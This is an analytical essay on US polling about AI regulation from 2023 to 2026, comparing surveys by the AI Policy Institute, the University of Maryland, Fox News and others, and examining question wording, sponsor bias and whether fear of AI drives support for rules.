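In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat both no regulation (78% to 8%) and a temporary ban on more powerful AI (66% to 21%). The institute favours stricter rules, and the wording of its questions raised support for them. But surveys by other sponsors, including some in which people first considered arguments against each rule, also found large majorities for mandatory testing. Support for a ban is much less stable. In the institute's survey, 63% chose a ban over no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory standards.

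### A sponsor with a stake in the answer

The AI Policy Institute is a think tank that says in *New Polling* (2026) that its job is to educate policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI". It wants that oversight to prevent catastrophes caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for legislation, so both benefit from high support for regulation.

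A poll's sponsor can influence the results by choosing which policies to ask about and which alternatives to offer. Time reported that in a 2024 poll by the institute, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal hardly anyone would oppose.

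Sponsors also choose what to emphasise. A chart heading in the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) states that among Republicans, "every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but the full results in *AI Toplines* (2026) include several measures below that level. Sixty-two percent of Republicans chose required government review of advanced models, 61% chose government-led standards, and 49% supported shared international standards. The institute does publish every question and answer, so anyone can check its claims.

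An early poll shows how much wording can matter. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for the institute in July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that August that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Three months earlier, 46% of adults had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Because YouGov did both polls, the difference probably comes mostly from the weaker wording of the institute's question, which was only about whether AI could eventually pose a threat.

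In the same 2023 poll, 56% of voters said they supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% said they didn't. If independents were as likely as Democrats and Republicans to think AI could threaten humanity, at least 19% of voters thought so but did not say they supported the agency.

### What voters chose in June 2026

The 78% figure comes from the question "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" Under the "No regulation" option, AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements", and users would be solely responsible for illegal activity. Under "Regulatory guardrails", developers of advanced AI would have to "implement safety measures and security standards". Their most advanced models would need protections against extreme risks, such as someone using AI to make a bioweapon or the AI "evading human control".

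The AI Policy Institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but this question gave no objection to guardrails. A voter who chose no regulation had to turn down protection against bioweapons and was offered no benefit in return, such as faster medical research. Earlier in the questionnaire, respondents had read two questions mentioning bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and a statement about losing control of AI.

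Other questions gave the lighter approach a better chance.

| Stricter option | Alternative | Chose stricter option | Chose alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Formal safety review before release | Light-touch oversight, mainly after problems occur | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

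The question about light-touch oversight opened with a warning that too much regulation could create red tape and slow innovation. The question about company-led standards included the argument that companies understand the technology best. When the alternative was more respectable, opposition to the stricter option rose from 8% to between 20% and 24%. The stricter option still won by at least 38 points each time, so one-sided wording can't be the main reason voters prefer mandatory rules.

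The institute also asked about single proposals, giving an argument for and against each. Seventy-one percent of voters supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, and 13% opposed it. Fewer voters, 59%, supported letting government experts test models for national security risks, and 23% opposed it. The argument against both proposals was that they would slow development and give the government too much influence. One difference between the proposals is who does the testing, and some voters may prefer companies to government officials.

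Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support testing by government experts (65% to 56%), but less likely to choose required government review (62% to 70%). Either gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error on each is close to ten points. But the testing question began by describing what the federal government was already doing under Trump, and some Democrats who like the idea of government testing may not have wanted his administration to do it.

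Support was highest when voters were asked only whether they agreed with a statement. For example, 86% agreed and 6% disagreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, and this one mentioned no drawbacks.

Another statement combined the claim that, as AI grows more powerful, "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with the claim that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed". Eighty-four percent agreed. This is the closest the institute came to measuring fear for humanity together with support for federal action, but like The Center Square's question of April 2025, it can't show how the two opinions are related.

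### Bans lose support when voters can choose safeguards

When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters preferred to ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was guardrails, 21% chose the same ban. The published results list no separate subsamples for these questions, so the same people apparently answered both. At least 42% of voters, or two thirds of the ban's original supporters, must then have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Most of them seem to have wanted some kind of rules more than a ban.

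The institute ran a similar comparison for data centres. Asked to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. The second comparison kept the ban's wording but added guardrails to the alternative. Support for the ban fell to 38%, while 47% chose regulated data centres. The poll's margin of error of ±4.2 points implies a design effect of about 1.85, which gives a margin of ±7.7 points on that nine-point lead.

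The data-centre ban lost only about a third of its support, compared with two thirds for the ban on powerful AI. This is probably because many people oppose data centres over electricity bills, water or noise, which guardrails on AI wouldn't address. The guardrails could include transparency rules and retraining for workers as well as protection against extreme risks, so the 19-point drop doesn't show whether voters were reassured about catastrophe or about jobs.

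The AI Policy Institute reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without guardrails. When respondents could also choose to have no data centre, Democrats split 44% to 44%, while Republicans preferred the one with guardrails by 54% to 29%.

An extra option also changed the results on state laws. In January, 33% of voters in competitive House districts said states should not be allowed to regulate AI. In the national poll in June, which added the option of letting states regulate until Congress acts, 16% said this. Half chose the new option. The institute counts them among the 70% who want states to keep some authority, but it could equally count them among the 66% who would accept Congress taking over.

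### No comparison between the two fears

The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) break down the June answers by gender, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Readers can't use them to compare voters worried about catastrophe with voters worried about jobs, because the poll had no question about which danger voters feared most. The closest question was whether voters were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, which could be anything from extinction to faked videos. Overall, 56% were more concerned and 18% more excited.

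Comparisons between groups give mixed evidence on whether worry about AI leads to support for rules. Among voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited and 44% supported a formal safety review. Among those aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited and 74% supported the review. Women were also more concerned than men, by 65% to 47%, but fewer women supported the review, 61% against 69%. More women were unsure about the review, and among people who took a side, support was 77% for both sexes.

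In YouGov's April 2023 poll, people aged 65 and over were half as likely as those under 30 to be concerned about AI ending humanity, so the worry that rises with age is probably not about extinction either.

### After voters weigh both sides

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters, recruited from opt-in panels. They read a briefing on each proposal and rated how convincing they found strongly worded arguments for and against it before giving a recommendation. Experts on each side of the debate had reviewed the text.

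Of these voters, 81% favoured making certain AI programs pass a government-run test before use, with support from 88% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. A new federal agency for AI had 74% support. Majorities had already found four of the five arguments against the tests convincing, so support for the tests did not depend on voters being unaware of the drawbacks.

The programme repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in summer 2025. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59% and 69% found each argument against the tests convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and 79% ended up supporting the tests. At least 48% of adults must have found the most persuasive opposing argument convincing and still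 supported the tests, which suggests they accepted that testing has drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

However, the Maryland tests were for AI that makes decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, hire an applicant or pay for a medical treatment. They would check for bias, law-breaking and poor security. The AI Policy Institute asked about the most advanced models and dangers such as bioweapons. The Maryland result therefore can't directly confirm the institute's figures, but it shows that voters want mandatory testing even when the risks are less than catastrophic.

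The 2024 survey asked about catastrophe in connection with an international treaty. Respondents read that more than half of AI experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction, and that other experts consider such fears unrealistic. Seventy-seven percent then favoured a treaty under which an international agency would inspect large AI projects and make sure that people could always shut them down, slightly fewer than the 81% who favoured tests for programs that handle loans and job applications. Support may have been reduced because a treaty is a bigger step than a domestic test, but these results don't show that mentioning extinction produces exceptional demand for rules.

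### The battleground polls of 2026

Both organisations also surveyed places with close elections in 2026. The AI Policy Institute interviewed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. It reported that voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 8% in the districts and by 81% to 6% in the states. Both polls used the same one-sided comparison that produced the national figure of 78%.

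The January questionnaire, published as *Generic Toplines* (2026), also included more demanding questions. After respondents were given an argument on each side, 76% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release and 10% opposed it. But only 49% supported a law to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent, while 23% opposed it and 28% weren't sure. Few people will have heard of the center, a small federal office that evaluates AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks.

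By June, support for making the office permanent had risen to 64% in the national poll. The institute had changed the question, adding a warning that a future administration "could eliminate or weaken" the office and a mention of its recent testing agreements with AI companies. The new wording may not explain the 15-point rise, because support for restricting AI exports to adversaries such as China rose by 14 points between the same two polls, from 50% to 64%, on an identically worded question. Something else must have changed, perhaps opinion, or perhaps just the move from polling toss-up districts to polling the whole country.

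The Maryland programme surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 House districts from late May to late June. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that support for a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation ranged from 75% to 83% across these places, and support for a government-designed test ranged from 71% to 85%. In the programme's national survey in February, 80% supported the agency and 78% supported the test.

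The gap between Maryland's 80% support for an agency and the institute's 64% is smaller than it looks, because the two surveys offered different answers. Maryland asked people whether they were in favour or opposed, and almost everybody chose one. On a question about autonomous weapons in the same national survey, only 1% gave no answer (Program for Public Consultation, 2026). The institute also offered "not sure", which 20% chose. Excluding them, 79% of the institute's respondents supported the federal office.

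Maryland's 2026 surveys seem to have left out the briefings and opposing arguments. Support for the government test was 79% in 2025, when respondents were given both, and 78% in 2026, so hearing both sides apparently has little effect on support for it.

A sponsor that takes no position on policy can still affect the overall impression its polls give by choosing the questions. The programme announced that Democrats and Republicans agreed on 82 policies, on AI and many other subjects, in every battleground it surveyed. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the programme chose its questions because earlier surveys had found bipartisan support for those policies. The percentages for each AI proposal are still informative, but the number of agreements is a poor measure of how often the parties agree in general.

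### Human control and superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 and used the results to promote a declaration of principles for AI. *AI Principles* (2026) reports that when voters had to choose between two statements, 77% agreed more with the statement that AI must stay under human control, with a dependable off-switch, while 11% preferred the statement that AI should have more independence because speed and scale matter.

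On a broader question, voters chose a statement combining human control, child protection, privacy and company liability over one favouring fast progress and few rules, by 80% to 10%. Among Trump voters, the margin was 73% to 14%. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) calls the overall result "a clear public mandate" for guardrails, but the question can't show which part of the package people liked.

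The poll is a weaker check on the AI Policy Institute's results than it appears. The two organisations present their results in the same layout and describe the sampling, weighting and attention checks in almost the same words, so the same team may have run the polling for both. Their results may therefore share any bias in the panel, even though the sponsor and the questions were different.

In February, 69% agreed that developing superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, while 9% disagreed and 24% weren't sure. Voters had no milder rule to choose in that poll. In June, they could choose guardrails instead, and 21% chose a ban, though that ban covered any system more powerful than those already in existence. In the June poll, 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until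 they can show that they can control it. At least 48% of voters must have both agreed with that and preferred guardrails to a ban.

The February poll also made voters choose between principles. Its published figures average 50%, which suggests that each one is the share of pairings a principle won. Keeping humanity in control of AI came first with 70%, followed by stopping companies from exploiting children with 69%. The prohibition on superintelligence won only 43%, so although many voters will agree to it, they want other things more from AI policy.

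### Which findings hold up

| Finding | AI Policy Institute | Other sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Few voters want no rules | 8% chose no regulation | 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out (Politico) |
| Most want mandatory testing or review before release | 65% to 71% | 78% to 81%, for AI that makes decisions about people (Maryland) |
| Most support a federal body for AI | 56% in 2023; 49% and 64% in 2026 | 74% in 2024; 80% in 2026 (Maryland) |
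| Most want people able to shut AI down | 86% | 83% (Future of Life Institute) |
| Support for banning more advanced AI | 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative | 69%, for superintelligence only (Future of Life Institute) |

The safest of these findings is that having no rules is unpopular. Politico, which has no policy to promote, found in May that about three in four Trump voters wanted the government either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies. Broad principles could be much weaker than the institute's mandatory standards, so the poll is better evidence that these voters want some regulation than that they support any particular rule.

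Mandatory testing also has strong support when voters are offered alternatives. In a May poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that wants safeguards, 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing of AI models, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% wanted no testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Quinnipiac similarly found 86% support for independent safety standards. The size of the majority is less certain. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, advertised a 20-to-1 margin for safety testing by the White House, while the AI Policy Institute's question about government testing produced a margin of less than 3 to 1. These ratios depend mostly on how many people oppose the idea, since 80% to 4% and 40% to 2% are both 20 to 1.

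Support for regulation looks weakest when a question presents China as the beneficiary. Two of the AI Policy Institute's lowest results came from proposals whose critics mentioned China: 55% for shared international standards in June, and 58% in January for reducing the legal liability of companies that test their models voluntarily. In March, RMG Research (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules for 33%, and 23% weren't sure. Some of the 33% might still support a testing requirement, since the question was only about risks. But a ten-point lead is much smaller than 78% to 8%, and opponents of regulation in Congress are more likely to talk about China than to argue for no rules.

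## The Fox News polls of 2025 and 2026: whether the federal government should do the regulating

In May 2026, 78% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But when Fox asked voters five months earlier whom they trusted most to regulate AI, no institution got more than 28%. Most voters want the federal government involved, but they also want companies and states to take part, and nearly two thirds doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly.

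A Democratic firm, Beacon Research, and a Republican one, Shaw & Company Research, run the Fox polls together. For each poll they draw about 1,000 people at random from a national voter file and reach them by telephone or text message, so the samples are better than the opt-in samples used in many polls about AI. On most questions, 1% or fewer of respondents are recorded as "don't know", so a Fox majority can include people who would have chosen "not sure" in another firm's poll.

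### Whom voters trust most

In the December 2025 poll, Fox News (2025) asked voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Eighty percent chose "careful development" to address risks within the United States, and 19% chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations. Mentioning China helped opponents of strict rules more in RMG Research's March 2026 poll, probably because that question warned that such rules might let China take the lead, while Fox's careful option included no such warning.

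Voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI. When asked whom they trusted most to do it, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while 11% said AI should not be regulated. The four-point gap between the industry and Congress is within the margin of error for that gap, about ±4.5 points, so the top three were effectively tied. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that men and voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred the industry.

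Fox split the federal government into two options, Congress and the president, which made it look less popular than it was. Together they had 35%, more than the industry or the states. That sum is only a rough guide, because someone who trusts Congress to restrain the president might prefer the states to a federal agency that the president controls. It's doubtful that the 28% who most trusted the industry wanted binding rules at all. The other regulators offered were all governments, and together they had 61%.

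### Why separate ratings produce majorities

In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked voters how much responsibility each of three institutions should have for regulating AI. Voters could give a high rating to any number of them.

| | Trusted most, December 2025 | A great deal of responsibility, May 2026 | A great deal or some, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech industry | 28% | 54% | 85% |
| Federal government | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) | 51% | 85% |
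| State governments | 26% | 39% | 81% |
| No regulation | 11% | not offered | not offered |

In a pick-one question, someone who wants both Congress to write rules and companies to test their products can choose only one. The shares can't add up to more than 100%, so when there are four or five reasonable options, each will usually get a minority. In May, the three shares for "a great deal" added up to 144%. At least 22% of voters must have given a great deal of responsibility to more than one institution, and about half or more must have given at least some to all three.

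The two questions also measured different things. A voter can think companies should be responsible for regulating their own products, because the companies know those products best, and still not trust them to do it. So the rise from 28% to 54% doesn't mean that trust in the industry doubled in five months.

The 78% who called regulation urgent included 40% who said "extremely" and 37% who said "very" (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The question mentioned only "the government", so some respondents may have been thinking of their state, although Fox News (2026) described the result in its news story as urgency for the *federal* government to act. The 51% who gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility are better evidence of demand for federal action.

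Among voters aged 65 and over, 84% called regulation urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. Older voters were also more likely to put protecting the public ahead of innovation, by 88% to 66%. In December, however, voters under 30 were more likely than older voters to prefer careful development. The alternative then was beating China, which may matter more to older people than innovation in general does.

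Even voters who want federal rules disagree about whether Washington should work with other governments. In May, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. Coordination matters more for extinction than for most other harms, because a dangerous system built abroad could kill Americans too.

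### Who should be responsible for safety

Opinion was similarly divided in April 2026, when Verasight asked respondents to pick one group that should be primarily responsible for AI safety. 43% chose companies, and smaller shares chose the government or an independent body. Companies were the top choice among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

People who had voted in 2024 were nine points more likely to want significant regulation than registered people who hadn't. Fear for jobs doesn't explain the difference, because 78% of each group expected AI to increase unemployment. Age might explain part of it, since older people vote more and, in the Fox poll, saw regulation as more urgent.

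Primary voters, who are the most politically active and the keenest on regulation, were also warier of companies. Only 37% of them made companies primarily responsible for safety, compared with 46% of other registered voters. Independent bodies seem to have benefited more from this distrust than the government did, with 31% of primary voters choosing an independent body, compared with 23% of other voters. Primary voters want much more regulation but are not noticeably keener to put the government in charge of safety. At most 32% of them could have chosen the government, compared with at most 31% of other voters.

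### Privacy and other reasons to want rules

Comparing only extinction and jobs leaves out privacy, a more widespread complaint. In April 2026, Fox asked whether AI helps, hurts or makes no difference to various things. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 63% said it hurts people's privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation in the United States, while 13% and 21% said it helps. Because the same people answered both questions, the margin of error on the seven-point gap depends on how much their answers overlapped, but it is at most about ±5.6 points before weighting, so privacy's lead is probably real.

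"Hurts" is in the present tense, which may have favoured privacy. Companies already collect people's data to train and run AI systems, whereas many of the expected job losses haven't happened. Fox didn't ask about human survival, so the poll can't show where extinction would have ranked.

Someone worried about privacy might want limits on what a company may do with medical records, while someone worried about extinction might want an off-switch for AI systems that escape human control. Neither rule would do much to address the other concern. If a poll asks only about extinction and jobs, support for regulation that comes from privacy concerns can wrongly appear to come from fear of extinction or job loss.

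Few people bring up privacy unprompted, though. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported how voters described their feelings about AI in their own words in June. Ten percent said they were afraid or called it dangerous, down from 16% in 2023, while 5% mentioned threats to jobs and 2% mentioned privacy or regulation. Yet Fox News also found that the share extremely or very concerned about AI in general rose from 56% in 2023 to 66% in March 2026. People may have become more worried about ordinary harms while fewer found AI frightening. That would fit YouGov's finding that concern about extinction was no higher in spring 2026 than in 2023.

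Data centres are another source of opposition that has little to do with either fear. *Voters question whether AI's promise outweighs its risks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in September 71% of voters opposed AI data centres in their area, but 52% favoured building them in remote places. At least 23% must have held both views, and fear of extinction would not explain that combination, because moving a data centre further away would not reduce the risk.

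### Whether federal law should override state law

Congress can override state AI laws in two ways, and polls don't always distinguish them. It can block state rules without replacing them, as a ten-year ban proposed in 2025 would have done. The Senate removed that ban by 99 votes to 1. Congress can also replace state rules with federal ones, as a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 proposed. For three years, that bill would override state laws on developing AI models, but not state laws on using them.

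The case for an override rests on the difficulty of following many different state rules. In 2025 alone, 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposes an override. A company can sell a chatbot differently in each state, but it can't sensibly train a separate model for each one. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's sponsors, said a clear federal framework would promote innovation and keep the United States ahead. The office of his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, argued that the federal government could better implement standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblowers, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. People who fear for humanity have another reason to want national rules, since a catastrophe caused by a model built in a state with weak laws would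 affect other states too.

Opponents say an override would cap protection just when AI is changing fastest. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". He also argued that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general also opposed an override. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* listed what states had already done, including laws against explicit deepfakes and against software that landlords use to set rents. Most of the 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws also let people opt out of some high-risk automated decisions.

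Much of the disagreement is about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", so an override with strong federal rules might satisfy him. James Steyer objected to the 2025 ban because it offered no federal protections, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

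Most polls that ask directly about an override find opposition, but opponents of an override paid for many of them. The Institute for Family Studies, one such opponent, sponsored the November 2025 YouGov poll in which 57% opposed using a defence bill to block state AI rules. In *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, the institute claimed majorities "in every demographic group", but its announcement, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, put opposition among Trump voters at 43%. The question also mentioned the defence bill, and voters might object to settling AI policy in that bill whatever they think of an override.

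A Demand Progress poll in December 2025 is weaker evidence. Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet, a New Poll Finds* reported that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose an override. The pollster told respondents that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, which would put many Democrats off any proposal. The questionnaire published by Demand Progress (2025) also shows that only people who called themselves Democrats got the question, so the "independents" must have been self-described Democrats whom the pollster classed as independents by some other measure.

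A Morning Consult poll for the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, also found that most registered voters wanted states to be able to pass their own AI laws, according to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 question is more useful because it offered a compromise in which states could regulate until Congress acts. Half of likely voters chose that option. Many people who dislike the idea of overriding state laws today might accept it if it came with federal rules.

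Voters also tend to want both state and federal government involved when a poll offers that option. More than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey favoured a role for regulators at both levels, according to Schneier on Security. In Fox's May 2026 poll, at least 66% must have given some responsibility to both. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center made adults choose who should take the lead, 52% said the federal government. A person could give that answer and still oppose overriding the states, since the federal government can lead without stopping the states from acting.

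### Fear of AI and distrust of Washington

Someone who fears AI will want federal action only if they expect it to help. Suppose one voter puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks a competent federal agency would halve it, but sees only a one-in-five chance that Congress would create such an agency. She expects federal action to reduce the risk by 10% × ½ × ⅕, or one percentage point. A second voter puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, agrees that a competent agency would halve it, and is sure Congress would create one. He expects the same one-point reduction. She thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely as he does, but she has no more reason to support federal action, and may have less if she thinks a bad agency would do harm.

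Many real voters share her doubts. Fox News (2026) found in January 2026 that 60% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, but 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly, so at least 23% held both views. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported that in the Morning Consult poll, 55% trusted the Trump administration "not a lot" or "not at all" to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 49% thought Big Tech benefited most from the president's AI policies. Someone who expects the companies to shape the rules might well prefer state laws or an independent body.

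Only 36% of voters had confidence in federal regulation in January, but 85% in May wanted the federal government to have at least some responsibility for regulating AI. Unless confidence rose sharply between the two polls, about half of all voters wanted the federal government involved without having much confidence in it. They may see the alternatives as worse. In June, 52% told Fox that Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 58% had named big government and 35% Big Tech.

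Much of the distrust also depends on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. Demand for federal action could therefore change after a presidential election even if people's fear of AI stayed the same.

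Republicans now have more confidence in federal regulation than Democrats but want less of it. In the Verasight survey, 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favoured significant regulation. Comparing the parties would suggest that people who distrust the government want more regulation, probably because Democrats differ from Republicans in other ways, such as being more willing to regulate business in general. A fairer test would compare equally worried people in the same party who differ in whether they trust the government.

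## Whether fear of AI leads people to support regulation: group comparisons and experiments

Americans who are pessimistic about AI want more regulation than optimists do. In an early 2026 survey, 83% of people who expected AI to be very bad for the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very good. The link to regulation is weaker for the narrower belief that AI could cause human extinction. In the one study here that isolates this belief, people who held it were more likely to support pausing AI research, but not reliably more likely to support a federal regulator. Fear also can't account for most of the demand for regulation, because many people who like AI want rules for it too.

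### What two toplines leave open

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards. These figures don't show whether concerned adults were more likely than others to support the standards, let alone whether concern caused their support.

In a group of 100 adults whose answers match the poll's percentages, between 59 and 73 are both concerned and supportive. In general, if a share *a* of the public holds one view and a share *b* holds another, the share holding both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

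If 59 people are concerned and support the standards, the other 27 supporters must be the 27 people who aren't concerned. If 73 people hold both views, only 13 of those 27 support the standards.

| Per 100 adults | Smallest overlap | No relationship | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned and supportive | 59 | 63 | 73 |
| Concerned, not supportive | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Not concerned, supportive | 27 | 23 | 13 |
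| Neither | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Support among the concerned | 81% | 86% | 100% |
| Support among the rest | 100% | 86% | 48% |

Concerned people could therefore be anywhere from 19 points less supportive than the rest to 52 points more supportive. The scenario in the left-hand column is hard to believe, since every unconcerned person would have to want the standards, but only a crosstab could rule it out.

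Safety standards are also too popular to be a good test of whether fear increases support. Because 86% of all respondents favour them, support among the concerned can be at most 14 points higher than the national figure, however strong the effect of fear. A more divisive policy allows a larger gap. In Politico's poll that month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 48% chose a pause, so support for the pause among those who saw the risk could be anywhere from 17% to 76%. These toplines are even less informative than Quinnipiac's, but a crosstab of the same two questions would be a better test.

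### Pessimists, optimists and frequent users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* includes a comparison of this kind. The center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026. It asked them what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years and whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI.

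| Expected impact of AI on the country | Share of citizens | Say the government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 43% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% |
| Very negative | 22% | 83% |
| All citizens | 100% | 65% |

The 40-point gap between the extremes is too large to be due to chance, even though the most optimistic group had only about 90 respondents. The gap's margin of error is about ±14 points, using the design effect implied by the survey's published margin. In the most optimistic group, 43% wanted more regulation and 53% thought the amount was about right, so hardly anyone thought the government had done too much.

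Pessimism about AI's impact on the country is much broader than fear for humanity. Views on regulation could also influence this pessimism, since someone who thinks the government has neglected AI has a reason to expect AI to turn out badly.

The gap also doesn't show who people want to do the regulating. Overall, 52% of citizens wanted the federal government, not the states, to take the lead, and at least 17% must have both wanted this and thought the government had done too little. The true overlap is probably much larger, but the center's release doesn't split the answers about federal leadership by pessimism.

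People who use AI often also tend to want more regulation of it. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reports on its early October poll in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Overall, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 62% among frequent users of AI and 57% among people who said they loved it.

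Only 26% of frequent AI users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who seldom or never used it. The overall figure was 40%, which implies that frequent users made up about 56% of the sample, if these two groups covered everyone. Nationally, 66% wanted more regulation, which would then imply that about 71% of the people who seldom or never used AI wanted it. The two groups therefore differed by 32 points in anxiety but by only about nine points in support for regulation.

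Users and non-users differ in age, education and other ways, so the nine-point gap does not isolate the effect of anxiety. Still, if anxiety were the main source of demand for regulation, the gap would probably be wider. The Center Square's April 2025 poll also suggests that anxiety is not the main source, since 61% of voters who took a position without choosing the threat answer wanted federal regulation, though the question's wording makes that figure uncertain.

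Navigator Research also let people pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with 33%. AI companies got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

### Similar fears, different demands

Comparing Democrats with Republicans is another way to test whether fear alone determines how much regulation people want. If it does, two parties with the same level of fear should want the same amount.

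In an April 2025 survey by four political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. Writing in the Cobb County Courier, the researchers described the parties as being "of one mind" because party made no significant difference after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. This finding is narrower than it sounds. Since most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The unadjusted 12-point gap still matters to politicians counting votes.

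Fear can explain only part of that gap, because the parties were only seven points apart (60% to 53%) on whether AI would threaten the future of humanity. Even if everyone who saw a threat wanted strict regulation and nobody else did, fear would account for at most seven of the 12 points. If seeing a threat raised support by 40 points, which is the difference between Annenberg's extremes, fear would account for about three.

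Later surveys found even less difference between the parties in perceived risk. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans put AI in the top two categories of risk for society. A few months later, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. Donald Trump had been back in office for a year by then, and some Democrats may have been judging him as much as AI policy.

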